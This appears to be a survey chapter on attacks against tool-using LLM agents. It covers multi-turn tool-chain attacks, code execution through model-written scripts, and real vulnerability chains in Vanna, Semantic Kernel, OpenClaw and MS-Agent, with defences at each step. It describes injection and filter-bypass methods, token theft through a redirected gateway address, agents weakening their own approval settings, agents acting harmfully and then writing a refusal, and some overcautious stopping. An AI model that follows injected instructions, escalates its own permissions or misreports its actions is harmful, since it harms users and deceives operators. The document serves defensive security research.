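Under the reasoning prompt, the model must identify everyone a call could affect, weigh the harm against the benefit in light of the whole conversation, and refuse if the harm is greater. In the first turn, this works better than any other defence: the agent refuses 29.8% of the time, and attack success drops by almost 29 points. But the planner reads the refusals and tries again. By the third turn, the refusal rate has fallen to 5.8% and nearly all of the reduction in attack success is gone. A test that stopped after one turn would have greatly overstated how well this defence works.

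ToolShield works better over three turns, but the attack still succeeds 78.1% of the time. Its guidelines came from earlier attacks in the same environments, so it may work less well in an unfamiliar one. In a separate test, *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ToolShield reduced the average success rate of MT-AgentRisk attacks from 84% to 55% across six models. That paper proposes a rival defence, so its results are unlikely to be biased in ToolShield's favour.

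Showing the attacker the exact text of a defence made the attack weaker. Li and colleagues tested this with four defences, and success after the third turn fell by 7 to 10 points. The attacker's planner stopped continuing the conversation naturally and tried to argue around the defence, for example by calling the request academic, which gave the agent new reasons for suspicion. A more skilful attacker would presumably have ignored the extra information. I would therefore conclude only that this planner used its knowledge badly, and would not generalise about whether keeping a defence secret helps.

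### Tests on newer models

STAC did much worse when Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), researchers at Meta, used it in *X-AgentRed* as a baseline for their own method of finding harmful combinations of tools. They generated 250 STAC scenarios for 30 simulated services, such as Gmail, Slack and Stripe. They gave the agents no fabricated history, so each agent had to perform every step itself, with up to three follow-up messages from the user. The attack succeeded in 6.0% of scenarios against Claude Opus 4.8, 9.6% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12.4% against GLM-5.2 and 14.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

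Better models may explain part of the drop from 91.2%, but the test also changed. Two judges from different companies had to agree that serious harm had occurred and that every user request had stayed benign. When Jung and colleagues accepted either judge's verdict for their own method, its success rates rose by 15 to 30 points. The kind of harm also differs. In one successful STAC scenario, a user asks the agent to run a scheduled batch job manually, and the agent starts 5,000 processes on a small server, which is closer to an accident than to a user attacking a company.

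The missing history probably matters a lot. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* reports that STAC succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.1 in 100% of the held-out cases. Li and colleagues describe that test as a static replay of chains they had already released. In the test where agents had to take every step themselves, the success rate was about one in ten, but the models were also different, so comparing the two tests can't isolate the cause.

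Persuasion without a prepared chain works better than these reruns might suggest. The customers in *TACT-Bench* don't see the shop's policy or its tools. Each has a believable story and a list of tactics, such as claiming that an earlier employee approved the request, and switches tactics when the assistant resists. Hashemi Rad and colleagues report failure rates of 28.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 33.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates include cases where the assistant made no forbidden call but failed to provide the permitted alternative, so the misuse rate is somewhat lower.

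That 36.0% is far higher than the 0.05% average that OpenAI measured for direct injections against the same model, but the two tests differ. GPT-Red tries to override instructions, which OpenAI has trained the model to detect. A customer who tells a sad story and claims prior approval isn't visibly overriding anything, so the model has to infer that the policy forbids what would otherwise be good service.

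When the customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate task in the same conversation, the failure rates rose to 42.2% for Opus 4.8, 51.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 50.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute this to trust built up earlier. Resending the full policy just before the attack didn't help either of the two models tested, so forgetting the rules doesn't seem to be the explanation.

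*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 often carried out harmful actions and then wrote a refusal, so a final refusal doesn't prove that the agent did nothing wrong. Anyone measuring tool misuse therefore has to check the agent's tool calls and their effects as well as its messages.

Dividing harm among harmless-looking parts also works when the attacker supplies the parts. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) altered skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. In a prescription-review example, one skill plays down a recently discontinued drug, another lowers the severity of its interactions, and a third leaves low-priority alerts out of the summary, so the doctor never sees the warning. Such attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 76.5% with Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark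 kept only attacks that had already worked once during construction, which pushes these rates up. The attacker here is also a skill developer, not a user.

Some evidence suggests that the newest models are better at connecting separate steps. *SEAM* (2026) gives agents computer tasks whose harm is apparent only when they combine information from different screens. Claude Opus 5.5, at low reasoning effort, never completed the harmful version, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 3.6% of runs. Opus 5.5 was also sometimes too cautious, stopping to name a risk in 16.0% of the matching harmless tasks. At high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of harm fell to 0.2%, but mostly because it didn't finish 94.7% of the runs. *SEAM* doesn't include an attacker who adapts, so the results don't show that these models would resist STAC or a persistent customer.

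### The sales assistant makes its calls

The customer who posed as an analyst wants a comparison of all the shops, so the simplest next step is for the model to call the query tool with every shop's identifier. If the tool runs the query through a database account that can read all the rows, it returns the rivals' figures as an ordinary result. The model then puts them in a chart, and the attacker gets the comparison without running any code.

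A more patient customer may be able to get private data without a forbidden query. Suppose the company lets customers see total sales for any group of shops, assuming that a total reveals nothing about a single shop. The customer asks for the total of ten shops and then for the total of nine of them. The rules allow both calls, and neither total alone reveals a single shop's sales, but subtracting the second from the first gives the sales of the tenth shop.

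Suppose the company closes these gaps, so that the query tool returns only the logged-in shop's rows. The call for all the shops fails, and the software adds an error message to the prompt. The model still tries to complete the comparison, this time with another tool. It writes a Python script to find the database password on the company's server, connect directly to the database and read the sales table. The model passes this script as a text argument, in the same field as the code for last month's bar chart. The request already exceeds what the customer may ask for, but the script is only text until it runs. Whether it then reaches the other shops' records depends on what the server allows it to do.

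## How a tool call becomes unsafe execution

A tool call has no effect until other software acts on it. For example, the sales assistant's script becomes dangerous when a Python interpreter runs it.

### Where data becomes code

Security researchers call a flaw "taint-style" when it lets untrusted input reach a sensitive operation. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) lists the main kinds that researchers have found in agents: code injection, SQL injection, command injection and path traversal. The software that receives the input determines what happens to it.

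| What receives the text | What it does with the text | How a valid argument can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Language interpreter, such as Python | Runs it as a program | A chart script also opens files or network connections |
| Shell | Works out which programs to start, and with which options | A permitted command contains another command |
| Database engine | Carries it out as a query | The query reads or changes more rows than the request needs |
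| Browser | Opens pages, clicks buttons, submits forms | The agent submits a form from somebody's logged-in account |
| File system | Finds the file that a path leads to | The path leads out of the permitted folder |

A Python tool is meant to run the code it receives, unlike a database under SQL injection, which runs data as code by accident. The sales-data company therefore can't solve the problem by blocking all programs. It has to tell acceptable programs from unacceptable ones or limit what any program can do once it runs. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide to the risks for industry and public authorities, describes a similar case in which a web application answers maths questions by having a model write code and then running it. An attacker words a question so that the code encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

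Some agents also run code where a developer might not expect it. *AgentLens* (2026) lists a flaw in a coding agent that loaded Python modules from the project folder without a sandbox, so a module that an attacker had left there would run. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which assembles 116 flaws in software built on or around language models, cites an advisory about vLLM, a program for running models. That flaw allowed code execution in the parser for Qwen3-Coder's tool calls. This parser turns the model's text into a function name and arguments, so the attacker's code could run before the agent called any tool.

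### Early evidence from agent frameworks

Remote code execution (RCE) means running code of one's choice on someone else's computer over a network. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) presented early systematic evidence that a user's prompt could achieve this. They examined 11 frameworks, libraries such as LangChain and LlamaIndex that developers use to build applications on language models. A typical application worked much like the sales assistant. The user typed a question, the framework put it into a prompt template, the model wrote code to answer it, and the framework ran the code and displayed the result.

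Liu and colleagues searched the frameworks for functions that take a user's input, involve a model, and end by running code that comes from the model's response or from the input itself. Their software traced the calls from the functions that application developers use down to the ones that run code. They found 20 vulnerabilities, and an attacker could trigger 17 of them with a prompt. Most occurred because the framework ran whatever the model wrote.

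They then attacked 51 applications and succeeded against 17. Sixteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed SQL injection. In 14 cases they could take lasting control of the server, and in four of those they could become its administrator. Seven of the 16 code-execution attacks needed no special technique to get past the model or any restrictions on the code.

The attacks failed against 34 of the 51 applications tested, but 13 of those 34 were malfunctioning and 10 couldn't run code. Excluding those 23, the attacks succeeded against 17 of 28. This success rate doesn't apply to applications in general, because the researchers chose many of their targets for using functions they already knew to be vulnerable. The attacks also succeeded much more often when the researchers could read an application's source code (58.3%) than when they couldn't (11.1%).

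Only two applications resisted because of a deliberate restriction on code execution. They used Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in a web browser, so the generated code ran on the user's computer and couldn't reach the server. Liu and colleagues note that few developers do this, partly because Pyodide supports fewer libraries and can be very slow to load the first time.

These applications date from the GPT-3.5 period, and developers have since fixed many of the flaws, but researchers keep finding new ones of the same kind. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, describes a tool that searches for prompts that reach sensitive operations. Its findings have received 23 identifiers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced model-written text towards such operations in 75 open-source projects.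 Developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five.

An agent can contain a risky function without being vulnerable. The preprint *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates this with three tools that contain the same command-execution call. One passes the agent's input straight to the call. Another first overwrites the input with a fixed value, so the agent can't influence the command. The third checks the input against a list of permitted values.

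Cui's analysis of 67 agent projects found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations, with signs of a protective check around only 12.88% of them. When Cui reproduced 22 behaviours, 20 had effective protection under the tested conditions, one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one was still awaiting disclosure. The 22 aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for all the operations, but they do show that a count of risky calls greatly overstates the number of exploitable flaws.

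Researchers have studied execution less than prompts. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About two-thirds were mainly about prompt injection, jailbreaking and similar attacks on what a model reads. Only four (4.7%) focused on tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escapes.

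### Argument validation

The usual safeguards between a tool call and its effects are, in order, argument validation, a command allowlist, approval and a sandbox. Many agents have only some of them.

Argument validation checks that the tool exists, that required fields are present and that each value has the right type. This stops a harmful argument only if its form differs from that of a harmless one. The check works for a field such as a date or a shop's identifier, where the software can reject anything unexpected, but not for a field that accepts a program, because a script that draws a bar chart and a script that steals a password are both text.

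A developer can make validation more useful by narrowing what the tool accepts. If the sales assistant had a chart tool that accepted only a chart type, a title and a list of numbers, the software could check each value, and the tool would have no field for a program. However, customers could get only the charts that the developer had foreseen.

### OpenClaw's command filter

A command allowlist names the programs an agent may run. It relies on the software being able to work out what a command will do before it runs. OpenClaw, the personal agent with the forged-sender flaws, shows how hard that is.

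Before OpenClaw runs a shell command, a filter analyses the command's text and compares the result with the allowlist. OpenClaw then checks whether the owner has approved the command. By April 2026, 77 (16.4%) of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues examined concerned this filter and its approvals.

They trace the group to a single design assumption that the text of a command is enough to identify what it will run. Before starting a program, a shell interprets the text by joining lines, stripping quotation marks, and replacing any nested command with that command's output. OpenClaw's filter used its own code to predict the result. Wherever the prediction differed from the shell's behaviour, the filter could approve one command while the shell ran another.

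OpenClaw's developers fixed three such mismatches between 22 and 24 February:

- The filter and the shell disagreed about how to join a command written over several lines. The filter could therefore miss a second command inside a permitted one.
- Some programs bundle many tools, including a shell, and choose one according to their first argument. The filter identified only the outer program.
- Some programs accept shortened names for their options. The filter blocked a dangerous option under its full name but let abbreviations through.

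The developers received and fixed these as separate bugs. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a longer list of forbidden patterns would only postpone the next bug. They recommend that the filter interpret commands as the shell would and reject anything it can't interpret with certainty.

They also suggest bypassing the shell and passing the program's name and arguments to the operating system as separate items. This is the better fix for the line-joining flaw because the shell no longer interprets the command. It would not by itself fix the other two flaws, because a bundled program still selects its own tool and programs still expand abbreviations.

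The lesson applies to any check on text that other software will interpret later. In the February snapshot of the advisories, eight concerned file paths. OpenClaw checked that a path was inside the permitted folder before following the links in that path, which could lead outside it. Seven more concerned a block on internal network addresses, which failed when someone wrote the same address in another notation. In both cases, the check has to test the file or address the system will actually reach.

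An allowlist of programs isn't sufficient even if the filter interprets every command perfectly. If the list includes Python, the filter can correctly identify the program as Python, but it doesn't check what the script does. A company whose assistant draws charts with Python has to allow Python, so the allowlist doesn't protect the company from a malicious chart script.

### Approval

An approval gate pauses a tool call until a person agrees to it. It relies on that person being able to tell what the call will do, which is reasonable to expect for a one-line command but much less so for a hundred-line script.

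Human approval also assumes that the approver's interests are at stake. This is often true of a personal agent, whose owner will suffer if a command deletes their files. But if the company behind the sales assistant asks the customer to approve the script, the approver is the attacker. The company would need one of its own employees to review every chart, which would defeat the purpose of automating them.

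Many systems reduce interruptions by storing earlier answers. This adds the assumption that a later command is the one the person approved. OpenClaw's "allow always" option stored the location of the approved program. For familiar wrappers, which are programs that only start another program, it stored the inner program instead. But it didn't recognise the bundled programs as wrappers, so an owner who permanently approved one harmless command through such a bundle could therefore have approved every command that the bundle's shell could run. The developers fixed this by writing a component that finds the inner tool, and OpenClaw now doesn't store an approval when it can't identify that tool safely.

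Finally, the agent must not be able to change or skip the gate. One OpenClaw flaw let anyone with a stolen access token rewrite the stored approvals as part of a longer attack through OpenClaw's central server. *AgentLens* also lists a coding agent that, when a user asked for code, could bypass the automatic checks a project runs before accepting a change.

### OpenClaw's sandbox

A sandbox limits what any program inside it can reach, so unlike the other gates, it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. That makes it the most suitable gate for code that a model has just written. It relies on limits that cover everything worth protecting and that the code inside can't change.

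Some early sandboxes were only filters inside the programming language. PandasAI, a framework for asking questions about tables of data, restricted which keywords and functions the generated code could use. Liu and colleagues got around the restrictions by using built-in Python features to reach the forbidden functions. PandasAI tried to recognise dangerous code by its text, so it had much the same weakness as OpenClaw's command filter.

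OpenClaw uses a stronger method for tool calls it runs in a sandbox. It starts a container with Docker, a program that gives software its own restricted view of a computer. The startup settings determine which of the computer's folders the container can open, which network it can use and which of the operating system's protections apply.

Before a fix in February, OpenClaw passed these settings to Docker without checking them. The developers had assumed they always came from the person in charge of the installation, but a malicious plug-in, an altered settings file or an agent session with permission to write to the settings could also supply them. An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore use one tool call to weaken the sandbox in which a later one would run.

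The worst setting gave the container access to the channel programs use to control Docker. Code inside the container could then use Docker to start another container with full access to the computer's disk, and escape through that. Other settings put the container on the computer's own network or turned off the operating system's protections.

By April, 39 of the 470 advisories (8.3%) concerned the container boundary, including two critical and 14 high-severity ones. Some weren't about settings, such as one about a remote view of the sandbox's desktop that anyone on the network could open without a password.

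The fix for the settings added 691 lines of code and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues take this as evidence that OpenClaw had never enforced isolation itself and had relied on Docker's defaults. The new code refuses to share any folder on a list of sensitive folders, or any folder that contains one. As they describe it, the list is mostly system folders, so it protects the computer better than it protects the owner's documents. They also recommend that containers have no network access by default, and that OpenClaw refuse any request to turn off the operating system's protections.

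AutoGPT, an early agent, had a similar problem in 2023. It ran each piece of code in a separate container, but Liu and colleagues recount that attackers could escape by overwriting the file that defined the container's settings. In both systems, the container could have worked as intended if the agent had been unable to access the settings.

### Harm by permitted actions

An attack can pass through all these boundaries and do serious harm without running any of the attacker's code. Suppose a customer persuades a shop's agent to send a refund they aren't owed. The agent calls the payment tool with a valid amount and account number, and the payment service transfers the money as designed. The harm happens at the payment service, so a sandbox around the agent's code wouldn't prevent it.

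Jing and colleagues place both unsafe code and a wrongly submitted form at the agent-execution boundary, but their interface contract helps distinguish them. A chart script should never be able to read a password, so one that does exceeds its capability. The refund is within the payment tool's capability, but the customer had no authority to cause it.

This difference determines which defences are useful. A developer can limit unsafe execution by restricting what the code can reach, without knowing why the model wrote it. The shop needs to know whether the customer is entitled to the refund, so it has to check its own order records or have an employee decide.

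Some attacks cause harm without the attacker supplying a program. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes prompts in ordinary language that lead agents to use up a computer's resources through the agents' normal functions. The paper's tests of 20 widely used open-source agents found 36 previously unknown flaws of this kind in 16 of them. A sandbox with limits on memory, storage and running time could still contain much of the damage.

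### The sales assistant runs the script

The company's software checks the call containing the script that reads every shop's sales. The call passes because the tool exists and its one argument is text. The company has no command filter, and a filter that allowed Python would have let the script through anyway. Nobody has to approve the call, because customers ask for charts all day.

The interpreter runs on the company's server with the same access as the assistant's own software. The script finds the database password in the server's settings, where secrets are commonly stored. Liu and colleagues observed that most of the applications they studied kept their OpenAI keys in such settings, where any code on the server could read them. The database accepts the script's login because the password is the company's own, and it returns the records of every shop. The script then adds up the monthly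 totals and draws the chart, which the assistant presents.

The customer never had the password, a connection to the database or permission to read other shops' records. The script had all three because it ran as part of the company's system. The execution contract prohibited this access, but the company never enforced it. The primary boundary is still the one between the user and the agent, where the customer's false claim gained authority it should not have had. The breaches at the tool and execution boundaries propagated from there.

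The attack may go further than reading the records. On a local copy of one vulnerable application, Liu and colleagues altered the main program file so that it gave false answers to other users. They also describe a change that sends the attacker a copy of the keys users enter. If the sales script could write to the assistant's program files, the customer could do the same to rival shops, and the change would remain after the conversation ended.

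The company could have prevented this without making the model harder to fool. The same script would have produced an error message in a sandbox with no network, no password and no access to the assistant's files. If the company had sent the chart code to the customer's browser instead, the script would have found only that shop's sales figures.

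## Complete chains reported in real systems

Researchers have found the sales assistant's weakness in software that people install, where a user's question can end up running as code on a server. Some other published chains also lead to code execution, but through a tool argument that redirects an internal connection. Others start from a document instead of a user's message. Almost all of these chains are demonstrations or reconstructions by security researchers, with no known victim.

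### Questions that run as code

Vanna is a Python library for asking a database questions in ordinary language. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) is the finder's account of a flaw in it, known as CVE-2024-5565 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Vanna answered a question in four steps:

1. It had a language model turn the question into an SQL query.
2. It ran the query on the database.
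3. It sent the model a second prompt, which contained the question, the query and a description of the results, and requested Python code for a chart.
4. It ran that code.

Vanna drew charts by default, so its standard settings enabled the last two steps of the chain. JFrog's *Vanna prompt injection RCE* (2024), the formal advisory, rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10.

The researchers first told the model to forget its instructions and laugh. It did, but Vanna tried to run the laughter as SQL and the database rejected it, so the need for a valid query acted as an unintended filter. The researchers got past this filter by requesting a valid query that contained their instruction as a piece of text. The database accepted the query, and Vanna copied all of it into the second prompt. The model then followed the instruction and put the researchers' command at the top of the chart code.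 In the demonstration the command only listed the files in a folder, but any other Python would have run the same way.

At the user-agent boundary, Vanna's developers had assumed that a user's question would not contain instructions to the model. The code that JFrog published shows that Vanna put the user's question and the query into the system message, and its own request for a chart into the user message. This gave the attacker's text a higher rank than Vanna's own request, so a model trained to rank instructions by role would have had more reason to follow the attacker.

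The assumption at the agent-tool boundary was that a query the database accepts is safe to reuse in another prompt. The assumption at the agent-execution boundary was that the model would return only chart code, which Vanna could run with its own access to the server. The primary boundary is user-agent, as it is for the sales assistant.

Vanna's maintainer responded by publishing a hardening guide, which each developer had to find and apply. JFrog recommends checking the model's output and running the code in a sandbox, and warns developers not to rely on instructions in the prompt. It calls this kind of attack an "integrated" prompt injection because the model's output is passed to a component that acts on it, whereas an "isolated" injection can affect only the text the model produces.

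The Vanna case was a demonstration. The vulnerability database GCVE (2024) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that a proof of concept existed and that a successful attack would give total control. CISA recorded this on the day the flaw became public, so the assessment provides little evidence of what attackers did afterwards.

PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, had much the same flaw two years later. According to *CVE-2026-61447* (July 2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, versions before 1.6.78 ran Python written by the model without checking the code's structure, restricting which libraries it could load, or sandboxing it. Someone who could influence the model's output through prompt injection could run any code on the host and take all the secrets in its settings. The entry gives the flaw the maximum severity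 score of 10.

If the injection is in the user's message, this chain crosses the same boundaries as Vanna's, and the same assumption fails at the last boundary. The sandbox is the most important of the three missing protections, because checks on a program's contents can fail, as PandasAI's did.

Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source agent framework, had a flaw in a less obvious place, the filter function of its in-memory vector store (MITRE, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution*, 2026). A vector store is a collection of texts that software searches by meaning, and a filter narrows the results. In May, Microsoft (2026) described the flaw as one of two critical vulnerabilities that could turn prompt injection into code execution.

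In Microsoft's demonstration, which RedGem reproduces, a single prompt opened the calculator on the computer running the agent. Security researchers often use the calculator as a harmless stand-in for an attacker's program. The prompt crossed the user-agent boundary, and the agent interpreted it and chose a tool. The harmful parameter then crossed the agent-tool boundary as if it were an ordinary value, and the framework ran it as code at the agent-execution boundary. Microsoft used a local model, so the demonstration doesn't show how readily a leading commercial model would have passed on the parameter.

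This flaw resembles SQL injection more than Vanna's does, and it is easier to fix because a search filter never needs to run new code. CraftedSignal's *AI Agent Frameworks Vulnerable to RCE via Prompt Injection* (2026) lists versions of the Python package before 1.39.4 as affected.

### A tool argument that redirects a connection

Averlon's *CVE-2026-25592* describes the second Semantic Kernel flaw. A plugin in the .NET version let an agent write a file anywhere on the host because nothing restricted the local path in the tool call. Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 1.71.0. Developers who couldn't update could add a check that accepted only approved paths.

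An argument can also specify a network address, which is how one chain in OpenClaw began. Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed the chain from the code changes that fixed it. It runs through OpenClaw's gateway, a server that passes messages between the messaging apps, the agent and a privileged process that executes commands on the owner's computer. Programs that connect to the gateway present an access token. The gateway accounted for 121 of the 470 advisories, more than any other part of OpenClaw, and seven of those 121 were critical.

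Some of the agent's tools accepted an optional gateway address. There was a reason for the option, since an owner can run the gateway on another machine. But before the fix, the software didn't check where the address led. The chain then went as follows:

1. An attacker gets the agent to make a tool call with the address of the attacker's own server.
2. OpenClaw's gateway client connects to that server and sends the access token while it is setting up the connection. The attempt alone gives the token away, even if the connection then fails.
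3. The attacker connects to the real gateway with the stolen token and is accepted as an operator, the role that OpenClaw's owner has.
4. As an operator, the attacker adds a program to the stored list of approved ones.
5. The next time the agent runs a command, the attacker's program can run with full access to the owner's computer.

The tool call in the first step contains no secrets or code, only an ordinary function name and a network address. The client adds the token later. The interface contract should never have let the address argument determine who receives OpenClaw's credentials.

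The attacker also no longer needs the model after the second step. They communicate with the gateway directly and use the agent only to start the approved program. By contrast, STAC's chains fail if the agent refuses any call, including the harmful one at the end.

Three parts of OpenClaw each relied on an assumption that failed:

| Part of OpenClaw | Assumption | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Message layer, which connects to the gateway | A caller that supplies an address is entitled to choose it | It ignores addresses supplied by agents and uses the configured one |
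| Agent's tools | An address in a tool call leads to a safe host | They accept only the local machine or a remote gateway that the owner has configured |
| Gateway's command handler | Anyone who may run commands may also change which ones have approval | It refuses requests to read or change the stored approvals |

Suwansathit and colleagues consider each of these assumptions reasonable in a system where nobody is hostile. Permission to edit the approvals is a greater power than permission to run commands, because the approvals limit which commands can run. The last assumption is still understandable, since an operator who can already run commands might seem to gain little from editing the approvals. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a separate protocol with stricter access for changing approvals remotely. They also observe that attackers often gain privileges on agents by rewriting the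 rules on what may run, and that in some reported cases an agent has weakened its own approval settings.

### Why the gateway flaws were worse together

Suwansathit and colleagues describe each flaw as moderate or high in severity, but the complete chain lets an attacker run code on the owner's computer. The usual scoring method helps explain the difference, because it scores each flaw separately and gives a lower score if the attacker must already have privileges.

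On its own, the redirected connection leaks a token but runs nothing. The flaw in the command handler lets an attacker change the approvals, but only with an operator's token, which the first flaw provides. An assessor who rated the second flaw assuming that tokens stay secret would have rated it correctly for a system without the first.

Validating the address alone would have stopped this route to a token, but anyone who obtained a token another way could still have rewritten the approvals. OpenClaw's developers fixed both problems.

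Describing the chain as "unauthenticated" remote code execution can obscure some of its conditions. The attacker needs no credentials at the start but must steer the agent. The forged-sender flaws described earlier would have been one way to do that on an installation that had both problems. The attacker must also be able to reach the real gateway over the network, since a stolen token is useless against a gateway that accepts only local connections.

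Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed the chain from code and don't report running it against a live installation. They mention three advisories, but their references list two, which cover three code changes. The same problem appeared in both the message layer and the agent's tools, so the chain combines two kinds of flaw.

### Instructions that arrive in a document

An attacker who can't message an agent can sometimes get it to read a malicious document. MS-Agent, a framework from Alibaba's model platform ModelScope, has a tool that runs shell commands. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that attacker-controlled content can lead the agent to run commands its user never wanted, a flaw tracked as CVE-2026-2256. eSecurity Planet's *MS-Agent Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Agents* gives documents and code repositories as examples of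 such content.

The user in this chain is innocent and may only want a summary of the document. The document enters at the system-environment boundary, where the agent should treat it as material to read. If the model follows instructions in the document, it gives the text the user's authority and breaks the contract at that boundary. The agent then passes a command across the agent-tool boundary to the shell tool, which runs it on the host. From the tool call on, the path is the same as if the user had typed the instructions.

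MS-Agent checked each command from a tool call against a list of forbidden patterns before running it in the shell, but CERT/CC reports that crafted input could get past this check. OpenClaw's command filter had the same basic weakness, since it also judged a command by its text. A list of forbidden patterns is weaker than a list of permitted programs because it lets through anything the developer didn't think of.

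eSecurity Planet names this check as the root cause, while the rule that Jing and colleagues use puts the primary boundary at system-environment, two steps earlier. These answers serve different purposes. A developer who wants to fix MS-Agent should start with the shell tool, because no patch can guarantee that a model will ignore what it reads. For someone tracing an incident, the document matters more, since it identifies who attacked and which other agents may have read the same text.

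BeyondMachines' *Critical MS-Agent Vulnerability Allows Full System Takeover via AI Prompt Injection* reported a severity of 9.8, a public proof of concept and no patch. It advised users to isolate the system and to disable the shell tool or limit it to a strict list of commands. Without a patch, disabling the tool was the surest protection, but it also removed one of the framework's main functions.

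Agno, another agent framework, was open to the same chain as MS-Agent but had no filter to bypass. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-37003* (2026), published in August, reports that in versions up to 2.5.8, Agno's Python and shell tools passed the model's arguments straight to functions that run them. An attacker with no account could place instructions in a web page or document and wait for an agent to read it.

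Outside content can also arrive in places that don't look like documents. Suwansathit and colleagues found four OpenClaw advisories in which text could reach the model through a Slack channel's description, the headers of an error log, the name of a linked resource or part of a file path. Developers had designed these to carry information, without considering that someone might write an instruction there. Any of them could in principle have started the gateway chain, because its later steps don't depend on who steered the agent. The primary boundary would then have been system-environment instead of user-agent. A malicious OpenClaw skill took another route, through an extension that the owner chose to install.

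### Attacks with real victims

None of the chains above has a documented victim. CraftedSignal's entries mark both Semantic Kernel flaws as absent from CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. They also give statistical estimates of the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, 2.91% for the search filter flaw and 1.95% for the file path flaw. An attack could still have gone unnoticed, and Microsoft told customers to investigate whether someone had already exploited the flaws.

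Forkast reports that attackers combined two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building agent workflows, to steal keys for language models and credentials for Amazon's cloud. One flaw allowed remote code execution, and the other was an insecure direct object reference, which lets someone open another user's data by supplying its identifier.

The Langflow attack confirms that real attackers combine flaws in the way the OpenClaw reconstruction suggests, and that the credentials stored in agent systems are worth stealing. It is weaker evidence for sequential escalation, because an insecure direct object reference is an ordinary web flaw that attackers can exploit without misleading a model.

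Another real attack began with a user's message but ended without code execution. Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and was instructed not to release the money. It was run as a public contest in which people paid to try to make it do so, and in November 2024 one participant got it to transfer about $47,000 in real money. The message crossed the user-agent boundary, the agent misused its payment tool, and the transfer went through as a permitted action.

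Among these cases, the chains that end in code execution are therefore documented in technical detail but have no confirmed victims, and the confirmed losses came by other routes. One possible reason is that such chains are harder to carry out than a demonstration suggests. Another is that an attacker who reaches a server through an agent leaves the same traces as any other intruder, so investigators never connect the break-in with a prompt.

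### Stages and boundaries

Several researchers sort attacks like these by stage. A kill chain lists an attacker's steps in order, from getting in to causing harm. Defenders use it to look for points where they can interrupt an attack.

One such model treats attacks through prompts as a kind of malware, called promptware. It has seven stages:

- initial access, by prompt injection;
- privilege escalation, by getting the model to drop its restrictions;
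- reconnaissance, in which the injected prompt finds out what the application can reach;
- persistence, for example in the agent's memory;
- command and control, in which the attacker sends new instructions over time;
- lateral movement to other agents, users or applications;
- actions on objective, such as stealing data or running code.

An attack needn't include all of these stages. Reconnaissance is unnecessary if the attacker already knows the target, for instance, and command and control is possible only after persistence.

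Suwansathit and colleagues divide attacks on OpenClaw into six stages. They took five from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' behaviour, and added one called context manipulation. At that stage, the attacker gets the model to make tool calls by changing what it treats as true, without running any code or bypassing any policy.

The gateway chain shows how the two models differ from each other and from trust boundaries. The table applies when the attacker starts with a message to the agent.

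| What happens | Trust boundary | Promptware stage | OpenClaw stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's message reaches the agent | User-agent | Initial access | Initial access |
| The agent takes on the attacker's task | User-agent | Privilege escalation | Context manipulation |
| The agent makes a call with the attacker's address | Agent-tool | None of its own | Execution |
| The client sends out the token | Agent-tool | None of its own | Credential access |
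| The attacker changes the approvals | Agent-execution | None of its own | Privilege escalation |
| The attacker's program runs | Agent-execution | Actions on objective | Impact |

"Privilege escalation" means different things in the two models. In the promptware model, it happens inside the language model when the attacker's text overcomes the rules, normally before any tool call. In OpenClaw's model, it means gaining the ability to run more on the computer, and it comes near the end. "Execution" is also misleading to anyone thinking in terms of boundaries, because in OpenClaw's model it starts when the agent issues a tool call, before the call has any effect.

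Counting the stages an attack covers is a poor way to judge how dangerous it is. A stage is something the attacker accomplishes and a trust boundary is a place in the system, so two stages can happen at one boundary, as the first two rows show. Morris II, a 2024 demonstration of a worm that spread between email assistants, covered five of the seven promptware stages. It stole data and sent spam without running its own code on anyone's computer. The Vanna attack covered only three stages (initial access, privilege escalation and actions on objective), but it crossed all three boundaries and reached code execution.

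*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) instead sorts attacks by their whole route. Of the three models, it is the closest to sequential escalation. In path P1, a crafted direct prompt gets the model to issue a harmful tool command, which immediately uses the system's ability to run code or change files. The Vanna and Semantic Kernel demonstrations fit this path well. Path P2 starts with outside content, which then reaches the model and a tool, as in the MS-Agent chain.

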